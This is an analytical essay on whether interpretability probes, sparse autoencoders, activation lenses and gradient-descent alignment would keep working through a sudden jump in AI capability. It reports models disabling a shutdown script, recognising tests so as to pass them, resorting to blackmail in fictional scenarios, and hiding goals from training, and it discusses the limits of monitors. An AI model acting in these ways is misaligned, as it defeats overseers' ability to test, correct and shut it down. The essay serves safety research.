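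Mappings of this kind are more likely to exist if capable models tend to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that they do. One of its tests used pictures with captions. For each pair, it compared the ten most similar pictures according to an image model with the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score was the fraction of the ten that belonged to the same pairs. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two in ten. Two models that both work with text should have more in common than this, so the upward trend is more informative here than the low scores. The trend is mildly good news for a takeoff made of small steps. It is weaker evidence about a model that has learned concepts its predecessors lacked, because a mapping can only carry over what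 the old model already represented.

When a model gets a new version, an old tool can at least serve as a starting point. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind needed sparse autoencoders for the chat version of Gemma 2. They compared training new ones from scratch on conversations with giving existing ones some extra training. Both methods worked about equally well, and the extra training was easier.

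### Recipe transfer: refitting probes on larger models

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) is a clean test of refitting a probe across model sizes. It used open models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Training on science and mathematics problems had weakened the models' earlier safety training, so they sometimes refused harmful requests and sometimes complied. The researchers tried to predict from the reasoning alone whether a model would refuse or comply. For each model, they fitted a new logistic regression probe on activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, and they compared it with classifiers and language models that read the text of the reasoning.

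The table gives results on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, for three sizes of the same model series. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 100, combines the share of safe answers a monitor identifies with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. The baseline guesses "safe" at random, as often as safe answers occur in the training data.

| Model | Baseline | Best text monitor | Probe |
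|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-14B | 14.0 | 46.8 | 54.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 44.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 |

The recipe kept working as the models grew from 7 to 32 billion weights. The probe covered 58%, 47% and 55% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect 100, with no clear trend. This is a fairer comparison than the raw scores, which make the middle model look hard to read and the largest one easy. The baselines differ in the same way, because safe answers were rarer in one model than in another.

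The probe's lead over text monitors is less secure than the F1 scores suggest. On a second measure, of how well a monitor ranks the examples without a fixed threshold, the probe for the 14-billion-parameter model scored 58.6 and the best text monitor 58.4. On a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a text classifier beat the probe by 61.1 to 54.2. Chan and colleagues also compared the probe with seven computer science graduate students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up superficial cues such as the length of the reasoning. The probe used the same 100 examples and beat both groups.

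This is good evidence for recipe transfer over a limited range. The largest model was less than five times the size of the smallest, all were well behind the best models of their day, and the only behaviour tested was refusal, which anyone can label by reading the answer. Google's use of probes on live versions of Gemini extends the range to a leading commercial model, but those probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which people can also label. Neither result covers a model's hidden aims, which are the hardest to label.

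### Evidence transfer: what happened to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also kept working on larger models. Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full commercial model, seven months after demonstrating them on a one-layer model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, acknowledges that nothing broke when researchers scaled the method up, but the team came to doubt how much anyone had learned from doing so.

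Researchers usually judged a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt the activations with a given number of active components. In the earlier example, a lie's activations (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) equalled 1.0 × (1, 0, 1) plus 0.5 × (1, 1, 0). They also equal 0.5 × (3, 1, 2), so a dictionary containing the direction (3, 1, 2) would rebuild them just as accurately with one component instead of two, and so score better. But if the model really used two concepts, that dictionary would have merged them into one.

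Researchers can check for such errors only when they already know the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Other researchers fitted sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. This may be because a random network preserves the structure of text. Some components in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the average scores can't show which. Because these scores don't distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, they can't be used to check whether a tool works on a new model.

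Smith and colleagues instead tested a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion weights, when the requests were wrapped in jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for a harder test with different data and new jailbreaks. Some of the harmless examples looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

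They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the harder test, because a classifier built from a few meaningful components should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. Ordinary linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier using one autoencoder component couldn't fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the harder test, and retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, so the autoencoder was probably losing relevant information.

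The autoencoders did help by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, such as closing brackets, which a probe could have used to tell them apart without detecting harm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do this kind of checking about as well. It also found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did worse on average than logistic regression under every difficult condition tested, including scarce data and wrong labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the mood changed. It reports that teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and that a component researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

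None of these failures depended on a jump in capability. The researchers had the right models, ample time and easy labels, and the method still did less than people had expected from its early demonstrations. A very fast takeoff would make such failures harder to notice, because the early demonstrations come quickly, before comparisons with simpler methods.

### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team responded by giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, and later changed its approach to research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drops complete reverse-engineering as the main goal and asks researchers to test their ideas on "proxy tasks", measurable problems in present models that resemble the problems they expect later. It recommends trying simple methods first, including black-box ones. For instance, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the team read its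 written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. After they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need white-box tools.

The approach requires only partial understanding. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of their July 2025 interview, Nanda suggested that if tools could detect, 90% of the time, 90% of the concepts a model uses, this should help people get by, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. If both figures held, a monitor would catch about 81% of the concepts. This would be very useful against a model whose bad behaviour draws on many concepts over a long task, but much less useful if the behaviour depended on a single concept that the monitor missed.

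*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability has to take on the extra work of dealing with a model's internals and then compete with black-box methods that don't, so the research that survives is whatever wins that competition, whether or not it produced any understanding. This objection has some force when models change in jumps. A proxy task gives strong evidence about the models researchers tested, but they would need to know why the method works to have reason to extend the result to a very different model. However, attempts to find out why had produced little that anyone could extend. The DeepMind team allows that ambitious reverse-engineering might still succeed with more time, which a fast takeoff would not provide.

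### Reading what models leave unwritten

The shutdown investigation worked because the model's written reasoning was informative. Chan and colleagues had already found cases where such reasoning misled readers. In one, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the instructions anyway. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative about what they are doing. If so, black-box monitoring gets weaker as models improve, and tools that read unwritten reasoning have to do some of the monitoring instead.

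When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This was a success for a white-box method on what was then a leading model. But subtracting the direction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so nobody knows what the rate would have been without that awareness.

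Researchers have to suspect something specific to find such a direction. Activation-to-text methods can reveal things nobody thought to look for, and in 2026 they became the most active part of Anthropic's interpretability work. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations in ordinary sentences. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced the same year, is a much simpler method that gives single words.

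A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each activation near the model's output would change if each activation at an earlier layer changed slightly. The rates depend on the text, so researchers average them over a large number of token positions to get one table J for each layer. Multiplying an earlier list of activations h by J estimates what h will contribute to the output,

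$$\text{readout} = \text{output layer}\,(J h)$$

and the output layer turns that estimate into a ranking of words.

Suppose a model has two activations, and that near the output a high first activation produces the word "Paris" and a high second one produces "France". At an earlier layer the activations are (1, 3). On average, the later layers turn each unit of the second activation into one unit of the first, and each unit of the first into two units of the second. The logit lens ignores this change and applies the output layer directly to (1, 3), which gives "France". The Jacobian lens accounts for it by applying the output layer to Jh, which is (3, 2) and gives "Paris".

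Averages can go wrong when some positions give very noisy rates of change. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting, so it is too early to say how well it will hold up.

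Both methods suit new models well because neither needs labelled examples, and the lens needs only the kind of gradient calculations already used in training. But the evidence they provide may be incomplete or wrong. A lens built from averages could miss reasoning that the model rarely uses, and a new capability might first appear there. Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that a reader can't trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, so the tool may make up the reasoning that people are trying to monitor. Anthropic's checks for recurring themes help with random inventions but would help less with consistent mistakes.

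Lindsey's update reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, but that a complete account of its mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team has shifted its effort towards translation. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools of this kind. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, even though it has full access to some of the strongest models in existence and every reason to want the tools to work.

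### Timeliness: fitting a tool and learning to trust it

Some of these tools are quick to prepare. Chan and colleagues' probe worked with as few as 50 labelled examples on both the 7-billion-parameter and the 32-billion-parameter model. It could often predict the answer when the model was only about halfway through its reasoning, so a similar monitor could stop a harmful answer before the model wrote it. A Jacobian lens needs many gradient calculations but no human judgement, and AI agents can do much of the neuron labelling.

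Finding out whether a method deserves trust has taken far longer. Roughly seventeen months passed between Anthropic's first demonstration of sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's decision to give them lower priority, and Nanda's team writes that it learned little about the central question in the first six of those months. Seventeen months is more than eight times the length of the two-month takeoff at the hypothetical laboratory with a new model every two days. Nanda's team now tries to get a clear signal on a new research direction within two weeks, which would be a large improvement, but that laboratory would go through seven models in that time. Anthropic's team has moved towards safety work that can be useful within 18 months, which makes sense for a gradual takeoff but would be too long for one that started next spring.

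### What steady growth can show about a jump

The evidence is encouraging for small steps from one model to the next. The methods for building linear probes, sparse autoencoders and neuron labels have all carried over from small models to much larger ones, and no published result covered here shows a tool becoming useless because a model grew. Current tools, once refitted, will probably work about as well on the next model in a series as they do now, with similar imperfections.

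Cammarata applied the tools of 2026, with help from AI systems of 2026, to both GPT-2 XL and Kimi K3. His work therefore does not show that existing tools would keep working after a jump, even though Kimi K3 is about a thousand times the size of GPT-2 XL, a larger ratio than the 237-fold leap of the laboratory that waited three years. Chan and colleagues likewise studied models that were weaker than the best ones available to them. In a jump, people would have only the tools and AI assistants that existed beforehand, and the model they had to read would be far more capable than those assistants. The natural language autoencoder comes closest to a counterexample, because it starts as a copy of the model it reads and so grows with it, but it relies on that model's own account.

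Averages also hide what a jump in capability would add to a model. Suppose researchers understood every neuron of an old model, and a new model kept those neurons and added 3% more, which implemented an ability no earlier model had. If nobody could interpret any of the new neurons, researchers would still understand about 97% of the total. A chart of that percentage over many generations would look almost flat, even though the neurons that mattered were among the few per cent nobody could interpret.

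Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a small example of how a capability can make older evidence unreliable. It was better at recognising tests than earlier models, which made a whole set of alignment results misleading from one model to the next. Anthropic's staff noticed because the 0% result was surprising compared with earlier models' results, and they had a good guess about the cause. After a large jump, many abilities would change together and there would be no recent, similar model for comparison, so a misleading result would be harder to notice and explain.

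If Cammarata is right, his account gives another reason to be cautious about extrapolating. Researchers looked at neurons in small, early networks, concluded that neurons in general were mixtures too tangled to interpret, and planned years of work on larger models around that belief. They made this mistake while models were growing steadily and there was plenty of time to check, and it happened to be too pessimistic.

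## Does training by gradient descent keep a model aligned through a sudden jump?

Unlike reading a model's activations, which helps only if someone can interpret them, gradient descent works whether or not anyone understands the model. Developers could therefore in principle use it to align a model that had just become far more capable than any they had studied. This is the main appeal of Pope and Belrose's argument in "AI is easy to control".

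The argument begins with the developer's ability to adjust every weight in a computed direction. Evolution could not adjust brains this way. It could change the genes that set up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but each person's values then formed during their lifetime, when evolution could not adjust them.

Pope and Belrose also argue that gradient descent tends to remove hidden aims. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply, quotes their claim that "the neural circuitry needed to make the secret murder plot can be dismantled" and rebuilt into circuits that improve performance. They expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes disputes that figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, partly because he expects a different kind of AI.

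### What gradient descent removes and what it leaves

A small calculation shows when the claim about hidden aims holds. Take the earlier one-weight model after training, when it multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3 and gets the right answer, 6. Now add a second weight, u, that serves a hidden aim. It adds u × z to the output, where z is the activity of the hidden circuit. The gradient of the squared error for this weight is

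$$\text{gradient for } u = 2 \times (\text{output} - 6) \times z$$

Suppose u is 0.5 and the circuit is active during training, with z at 1. The output is 6.5, the gradient is 1, and a step of 0.05 lowers u to 0.45. If the first weight stays at 3, further steps take u towards zero, and the hidden aim disappears without anyone having known about it. But if the circuit activates only when the model sees an opportunity that never comes up in training, z and the gradient are both 0, and u stays at 0.5 however long training continues.

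In real networks, however, circuits share weights, so training for other purposes can damage an idle one. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step. Pope and Belrose's argument is therefore strong for a plot that uses up capacity the model needs for its work, but weaker for an aim that takes up almost no capacity. *Some quick thoughts* raises a worse case, in which the aim helps the model do well in training. A capable model with almost any long-term goal might realise that it needs a high training score to pursue that goal later. Gradient descent would then improve the skills behind the high score and leave the goal unchanged, because many different goals would lead to the same score.

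*Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer Noosphere89, collects reasons to think it would be very hard for such a model to protect its goal from training. Gradient descent updates each weight according to that weight's own effect on the error, so a circuit that affects the output can't shield itself. Nor can a circuit preserve itself by making a higher error now lead to a lower one later, because gradient descent doesn't take such trade-offs into account. A circuit might also be set up so that performance would collapse if training altered it, but gradient descent responds only to the effects of tiny changes, so it would cause the collapse and then repair the damage.

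According to the essay, the protections apply fully only if the model's outputs don't affect its future training data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the results of its own actions, so a model with a hidden aim could act in ways that lead to experiences that strengthen that aim. This exception matters more now than it did in 2023, because reinforcement learning has grown since 2024 and now makes up much of the training that makes models more capable.

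Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, agreed with Pope and Belrose that gradient-based training makes it harder for a model to keep thoughts that don't help its performance. Marks worried more about what developers reward. People can reward only what looks good to them, so gradient descent reinforces behaviour that looks good even when it isn't. For example, if developers reward a model whenever someone presses a thumbs-up button, the model might come to value either happy users or button presses. Both values produce the same behaviour as long as users press the button exactly when they are happy.

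Marks thought these problems could emerge suddenly as models grow. Training can't reward a model for tricking its evaluators until the model can do so, and a model can't value the button until it knows the button exists. This directly threatens alignment across a jump, because the same reward could produce honest behaviour in one model and deception in its successor, even if gradient descent works perfectly in both.

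Marks was very optimistic about models not much smarter than people, but asked for a stronger argument about models far smarter than that. The hope that each generation of models can help control the next is most plausible when each model is 20% better than the last. It is much less plausible when the next model is 237 times better, because there are no intermediate models to help control it.

### The sharp left turn and the lesson of evolution

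The best-known argument that alignment would fail in a sudden jump is in Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that some AI system will eventually generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering, without specific practice at its most impressive feats. Soares predicts that the system's alignment will then turn out to have been shallow. Recursive self-improvement could cause this jump, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

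Soares's argument depends on an asymmetry between capabilities and goals. Very different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, much as counting apples and counting coins both teach arithmetic. Training on almost anything difficult therefore pushes a system towards general competence, which Soares calls an "attractor well". That competence can serve many different goals, and nothing of similar strength pulls the system towards the goals people want it to have. Soares also expects better reasoning to undermine some of the trained restraints. For example, a system that accepts shutdown out of habit may stop accepting it once it understands that shutdown would keep it from achieving its goals.

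Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, which gave them desires for food and sex. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception instead of making reproduction their overriding goal. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares compares well-behaved models to squirrels that reproduce successfully and have not invented birth control. He argues that their behaviour so far is hardly evidence of what they would do if they became much smarter.

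The argument is hard to test because it discounts good behaviour in advance, and Soares conceded that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late. Soares could imagine changing course if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but did not say which ones. Models have become much more capable since 2022 without a general collapse of their alignment, which should count somewhat against the prediction, although nobody can say how much.

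Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human capabilities jumped because culture let people pass on what they had learned. For most of history before that, animals learned a great deal during their lives but lost nearly all of it when they died, and only genes carried information reliably to the next generation.

In Pope's rough calculation, a brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Capabilities leapt because culture began to preserve some of what brains learned, almost all of which had previously been lost.

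AI training has no comparable store of wasted learning. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, and what it learns stays in its weights. Researchers have tried using an outer learning process to train an inner one, but in Pope's example the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation. A hidden gap of a billion times, or even 100,000 times, seems very unlikely in systems like these.

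Pope also rejects the lesson about goals drawn from human evolution. Pope argues that modern people have new brains that learned their values in modern surroundings, rather than values their ancestors learned elsewhere and carried with them. We would therefore expect people to develop a taste for ice cream when eating it is rewarding. An AI that behaved well in training and badly in use would be a different case, because the same trained system would be acting in both settings.

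Pope concludes from this that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since an explanation for one case rarely applies in full to another. The objection is reasonable, but Pope has still removed the most striking support for Soares's position. Soares's remaining argument is the asymmetry between capabilities and goals, which doesn't depend on evolution and which Pope's account of culture doesn't answer. Byrnes's later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision an AI would have, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

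### Would the methods survive a fast takeoff?

Pope thinks a fast takeoff could come from AI systems doing AI research, or from systems that seek out new training data for skills they lack. Pope expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working in both cases, because they have kept working through the advances made by human researchers. Pope lists eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances would catastrophically interfere with any of the techniques.

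This is a claim about recipe transfer, and the record since then partly supports it. Developers still train models on feedback, and this still works on models far larger than those of 2023. But most of Pope's advances improved efficiency, such as better optimisers and methods for spreading training across chips. They changed how developers reached a given level of ability more than what models did with it. When Anthropic's models began to act through software tools, a recipe that had been adequate for conversation was no longer enough. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4, whose alignment training had been almost entirely ordinary chat, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one fictional scenario.

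A reader of the optimistic essay asked whether someone might find a learning algorithm much more efficient than gradient descent. Noosphere89 was largely undecided about that, but assumed a fast takeoff for the sake of argument and gave three reasons why the essay's alignment methods would still work.

One reason was that developers keep the same AI throughout a training run, whereas evolution starts each generation with fresh brains. The argument applies well to a single run that crosses a threshold, since values learned early at least have a chance to persist. It wouldn't apply if automated research trained a new model from scratch every two days, or to the first model built with a new learning algorithm, because developers would have to instil the values again. Pope's essay acknowledges that developers do train new models from scratch. *Some quick thoughts* argues that even within one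 run, nothing makes gradient descent preserve old goals when it installs a smarter way of thinking that could score well with different ones.

Noosphere89 also argued that a fast takeoff would not make human values harder to learn. Genes can't specify a person's values in detail, yet simple reward circuits reliably give most people empathy for their friends and families. Developers who control gradient descent can do what those circuits do. During automated research, this works only while someone can still judge which behaviour to reward, and the judges might be AI systems whose own values are in question. In a single run that crosses a threshold, the model would probably understand human values very well from reading so much about them, but Marks worries that it would also understand its evaluators. A new algorithm might learn values just as easily, but only if developers could control what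 it found rewarding, as Noosphere89 acknowledged.

The remaining reason was that gradient descent would keep correcting hidden aims. It probably would, if those aims are active in training and make performance worse. This would reduce some of the danger in a single training run and in automated research that keeps using gradient descent, but none of the danger if the new algorithm doesn't use it. Another reader imagined a process that repeatedly finds the best learning algorithm so far and uses it to improve the whole search. Noosphere89 agreed that the entire case would be weaker if evolutionary methods succeeded, but expected them to lose out because they can't exploit gradients.

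Noosphere89 later retitled the essay to say that the author no longer endorsed this version and that a new one would follow. The three reasons still deserve an answer on their merits, and they are strongest when the training method is familiar and evaluators can still keep up with the model.

More recent optimism depends on there being no jump. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) describes researchers who have become much less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He thinks the problem has turned out less hard than people feared, since developers can get alignment wrong repeatedly without disaster, and he gave the smoothness of progress as one reason. Jan Leike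 of Anthropic says that the company can develop its safeguards step by step with its models. These are good reasons for optimism if progress is gradual, but most of them would no longer apply in a discontinuous jump.

### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

After the failures of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to find training that would work in situations its developers had not anticipated. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

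Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations similar to those in the test, but this helped surprisingly little. The examples worked much better when the AI also explained its values. The most efficient data was a set of conversations quite different from the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice without taking any action itself.

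| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| more examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises users on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 19%. Training on the advice also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit, where training on imitations of the test had not helped. This is encouraging evidence that training can teach a model something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

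In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports a similar result in open models from a team led by Chloe Li. Training on documents explaining the intended values, followed by examples of good behaviour, cut misaligned behaviour from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B.

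Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training had attached partly to the Claude character. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Anthropic reports no blackmail in this test by any model since Claude Haiku 4.5, but that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios. In scenarios very different from those, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than later models did.

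These tests put a model of roughly fixed ability into new situations. A jump would also change the model's ability, and the nearest evidence comes from experiments that continue training after the values have been trained in. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them with extra alignment training, and then gave all four reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others. But this reinforcement learning targeted harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Li's team did not test its method under reinforcement learning.

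OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined how a model's alignment changes when later training has a different purpose. The researchers trained a model on documents depicting misaligned AIs, which made it less aligned in closely related tests. This effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Training on documents about aligned AIs instead made no substantial difference in more realistic tests of conversation and tool use. OpenAI presents these as early results and hopes that other versions of the method will do better. It is reassuring that bad influences faded, but good ones could fade in the same way, and training in reasoning is among the main ways that models have recently become more capable.

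Anthropic has since begun to automate alignment training, which would help it keep up if new models arrived every few days. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes early success on ten kinds of failure. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the kind of training a developer would most likely use to produce a jump.

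## What if the jump comes from a new kind of AI?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from language models, which learn first by predicting text. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the most dangerous systems to learn differently. If he is right, past results from probes, sparse autoencoders and alignment training may be weak evidence about how these methods would work on those systems.

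### Why evidence from language models might not transfer

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to agree in advance to disavow their essay if powerful AI turned out to need a meaningfully different kind of training. They could still maintain that such AI was easy to control, but they would need a new argument. Different AI algorithms can have almost nothing in common, and Byrnes thinks the properties of one may be worthless as evidence about another. For future systems trained much like today's, he found both the optimistic and the pessimistic accounts plausible.

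Byrnes's alternative is "brain-like AGI", which would use the same learning methods as the human brain. Nobody has built one. He classes it as a form of reinforcement learning in which the system learns a model of the world, considers plans, and uses a component called the critic to estimate how much reward each plan will bring.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that the difference matters for alignment because language models get most of their ability, and their decent behaviour with it, from imitating people. In a partly invented example, a model's chance of writing a correct difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after training on feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this example, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten by which the chance improves. The decent behaviour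 carries over because people who write kindly are seldom hiding a scheme. A brain-like system would learn that people are kind to each other, but it wouldn't want to be kind itself unless its developers found a reward that made it want to, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one. He also thinks reinforcement learning is pushing language models somewhat in this direction.

Pope and Belrose's claim that training dismantles secret plots would be weaker too. People can harbour a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts. Byrnes's guess is that temporal-difference learning, which mainly edits the desires of such systems, is much cruder than gradient descent on a language model. In its simplest form, the critic stores a value for each situation and corrects it when the system passes through:

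$$\text{new value} = \text{old value} + \alpha\,(\text{reward} + \text{value of next situation} - \text{old value})$$

Here α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the critic gives a value of 5 to a situation in which nobody can switch the system off. If the system never reaches that situation, the correction never happens and the value stays at 5, however often the system considers the situation when planning. Unlike the hidden circuit in the earlier two-weight example, this desire can be active and still survive. Practical systems share weights between situations, so other training might change the value, but only incidentally.

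### Learning that never stops

Byrnes thinks the decisive change would be open-ended autonomous learning, in which a system generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero could do this in chess because the rules determine who has won. Proof-checking software can similarly determine whether a proof is correct. But people developed mathematics without proof checkers, by judging which ideas made sense. They use the same judgement in business and military strategy, where no software can check whether an idea is good.

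Byrnes gives the same answer to Pope's argument about culture. He thinks the argument covers the generation and transmission of ideas but neglects their selection and accumulation. He uses Soares's term "sharp left turn" for the arrival of AI that can do all of this, whether or not it arrives overnight.

Such a system would keep changing its weights as it worked. Its intentions might be good at one moment, but "it becomes a different AGI as you run it", as Byrnes puts it in *Foom & Doom 2*, because it would keep finding new options and new ways of thinking about its surroundings.

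A language model can take notes instead, but Byrnes doubts that notes are enough. In the discussion under *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it would fail on tricky questions the books don't answer directly, because the ideas build on one another and the model would have to work through all of them again in the few steps it has for each new token. A student doesn't have to start again with every sentence, because her brain changes as she reads.

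One reader replied that a model might learn to write explanations that its own early layers could use quickly, though nobody had run the experiment. The same reader thought that AI research might not need many new concepts of this depth, because models already know the relevant fields. The second point matters more for takeoff, because if it is right, language models could automate AI research without ever learning in Byrnes's sense. Byrnes warns against reading the post as an argument that language models can't reach superintelligence.

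### How little warning Byrnes expects

"Foom" is old slang for a sudden takeoff. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet found. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design fits into a small genome, and humans invented farming, science and computers without a redesign. He expects very quick progress once someone finds the core.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate in 2025 |
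|---|---|
| Time until the new paradigm arrives | probably 5–25 years |
| Hardware needed to train a human-level system | about one gaming graphics card |
| Length of one training run, with somewhat more hardware | a couple of weeks |
| Research between "clearly relevant to AGI" and superintelligence | 0–30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that research | 0–2 years |

At the low end, one training run would pass both marks, perhaps in the same week. This wouldn't require AI to improve itself, and a small group could do it. Developers might still be testing the system when it became superintelligent, and their tests could mislead them, because a system that fails a test might work out the answer a day later.

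Byrnes says these numbers are guesses, based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. Early in 2026, in Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used to describe the future of language models, and admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised him. He still expected a different paradigm, and in July he was planning for one in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

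In 2025 he answered the objection that someone would already have found such a core by pointing out that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI appeared in November 2026. This supports his view that a long-missing idea can turn up suddenly, but counts against his prediction that language models would remain research aids about as useful as a good code editor.

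### What would happen to each tool

Byrnes counts brain-like AGI as machine learning, so it would still have weights and activations, and developers could record all of them. But they might not be able to interpret the recordings with their tools.

A fitted probe would become unreliable as the model kept learning, even if no one released a new model. The earlier three-number probe gives a lie a score of 2.0 and flags anything above 0. Suppose each day of learning lowers the lie's first activation by 0.2 and raises its second by 0.2. The probe weights these activations by 2 and −1, so the score falls by 0.6 a day. After three days the score is 0.2 and the probe still catches the lie, but after four days it is −0.4 and the probe misses it.

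Refitting the probe would fix this. Chan and colleagues found that a probe needs few labelled examples, so developers could probably refit one in minutes, every day. They would have to use a frozen copy of the system, because the system might otherwise learn from the examples.

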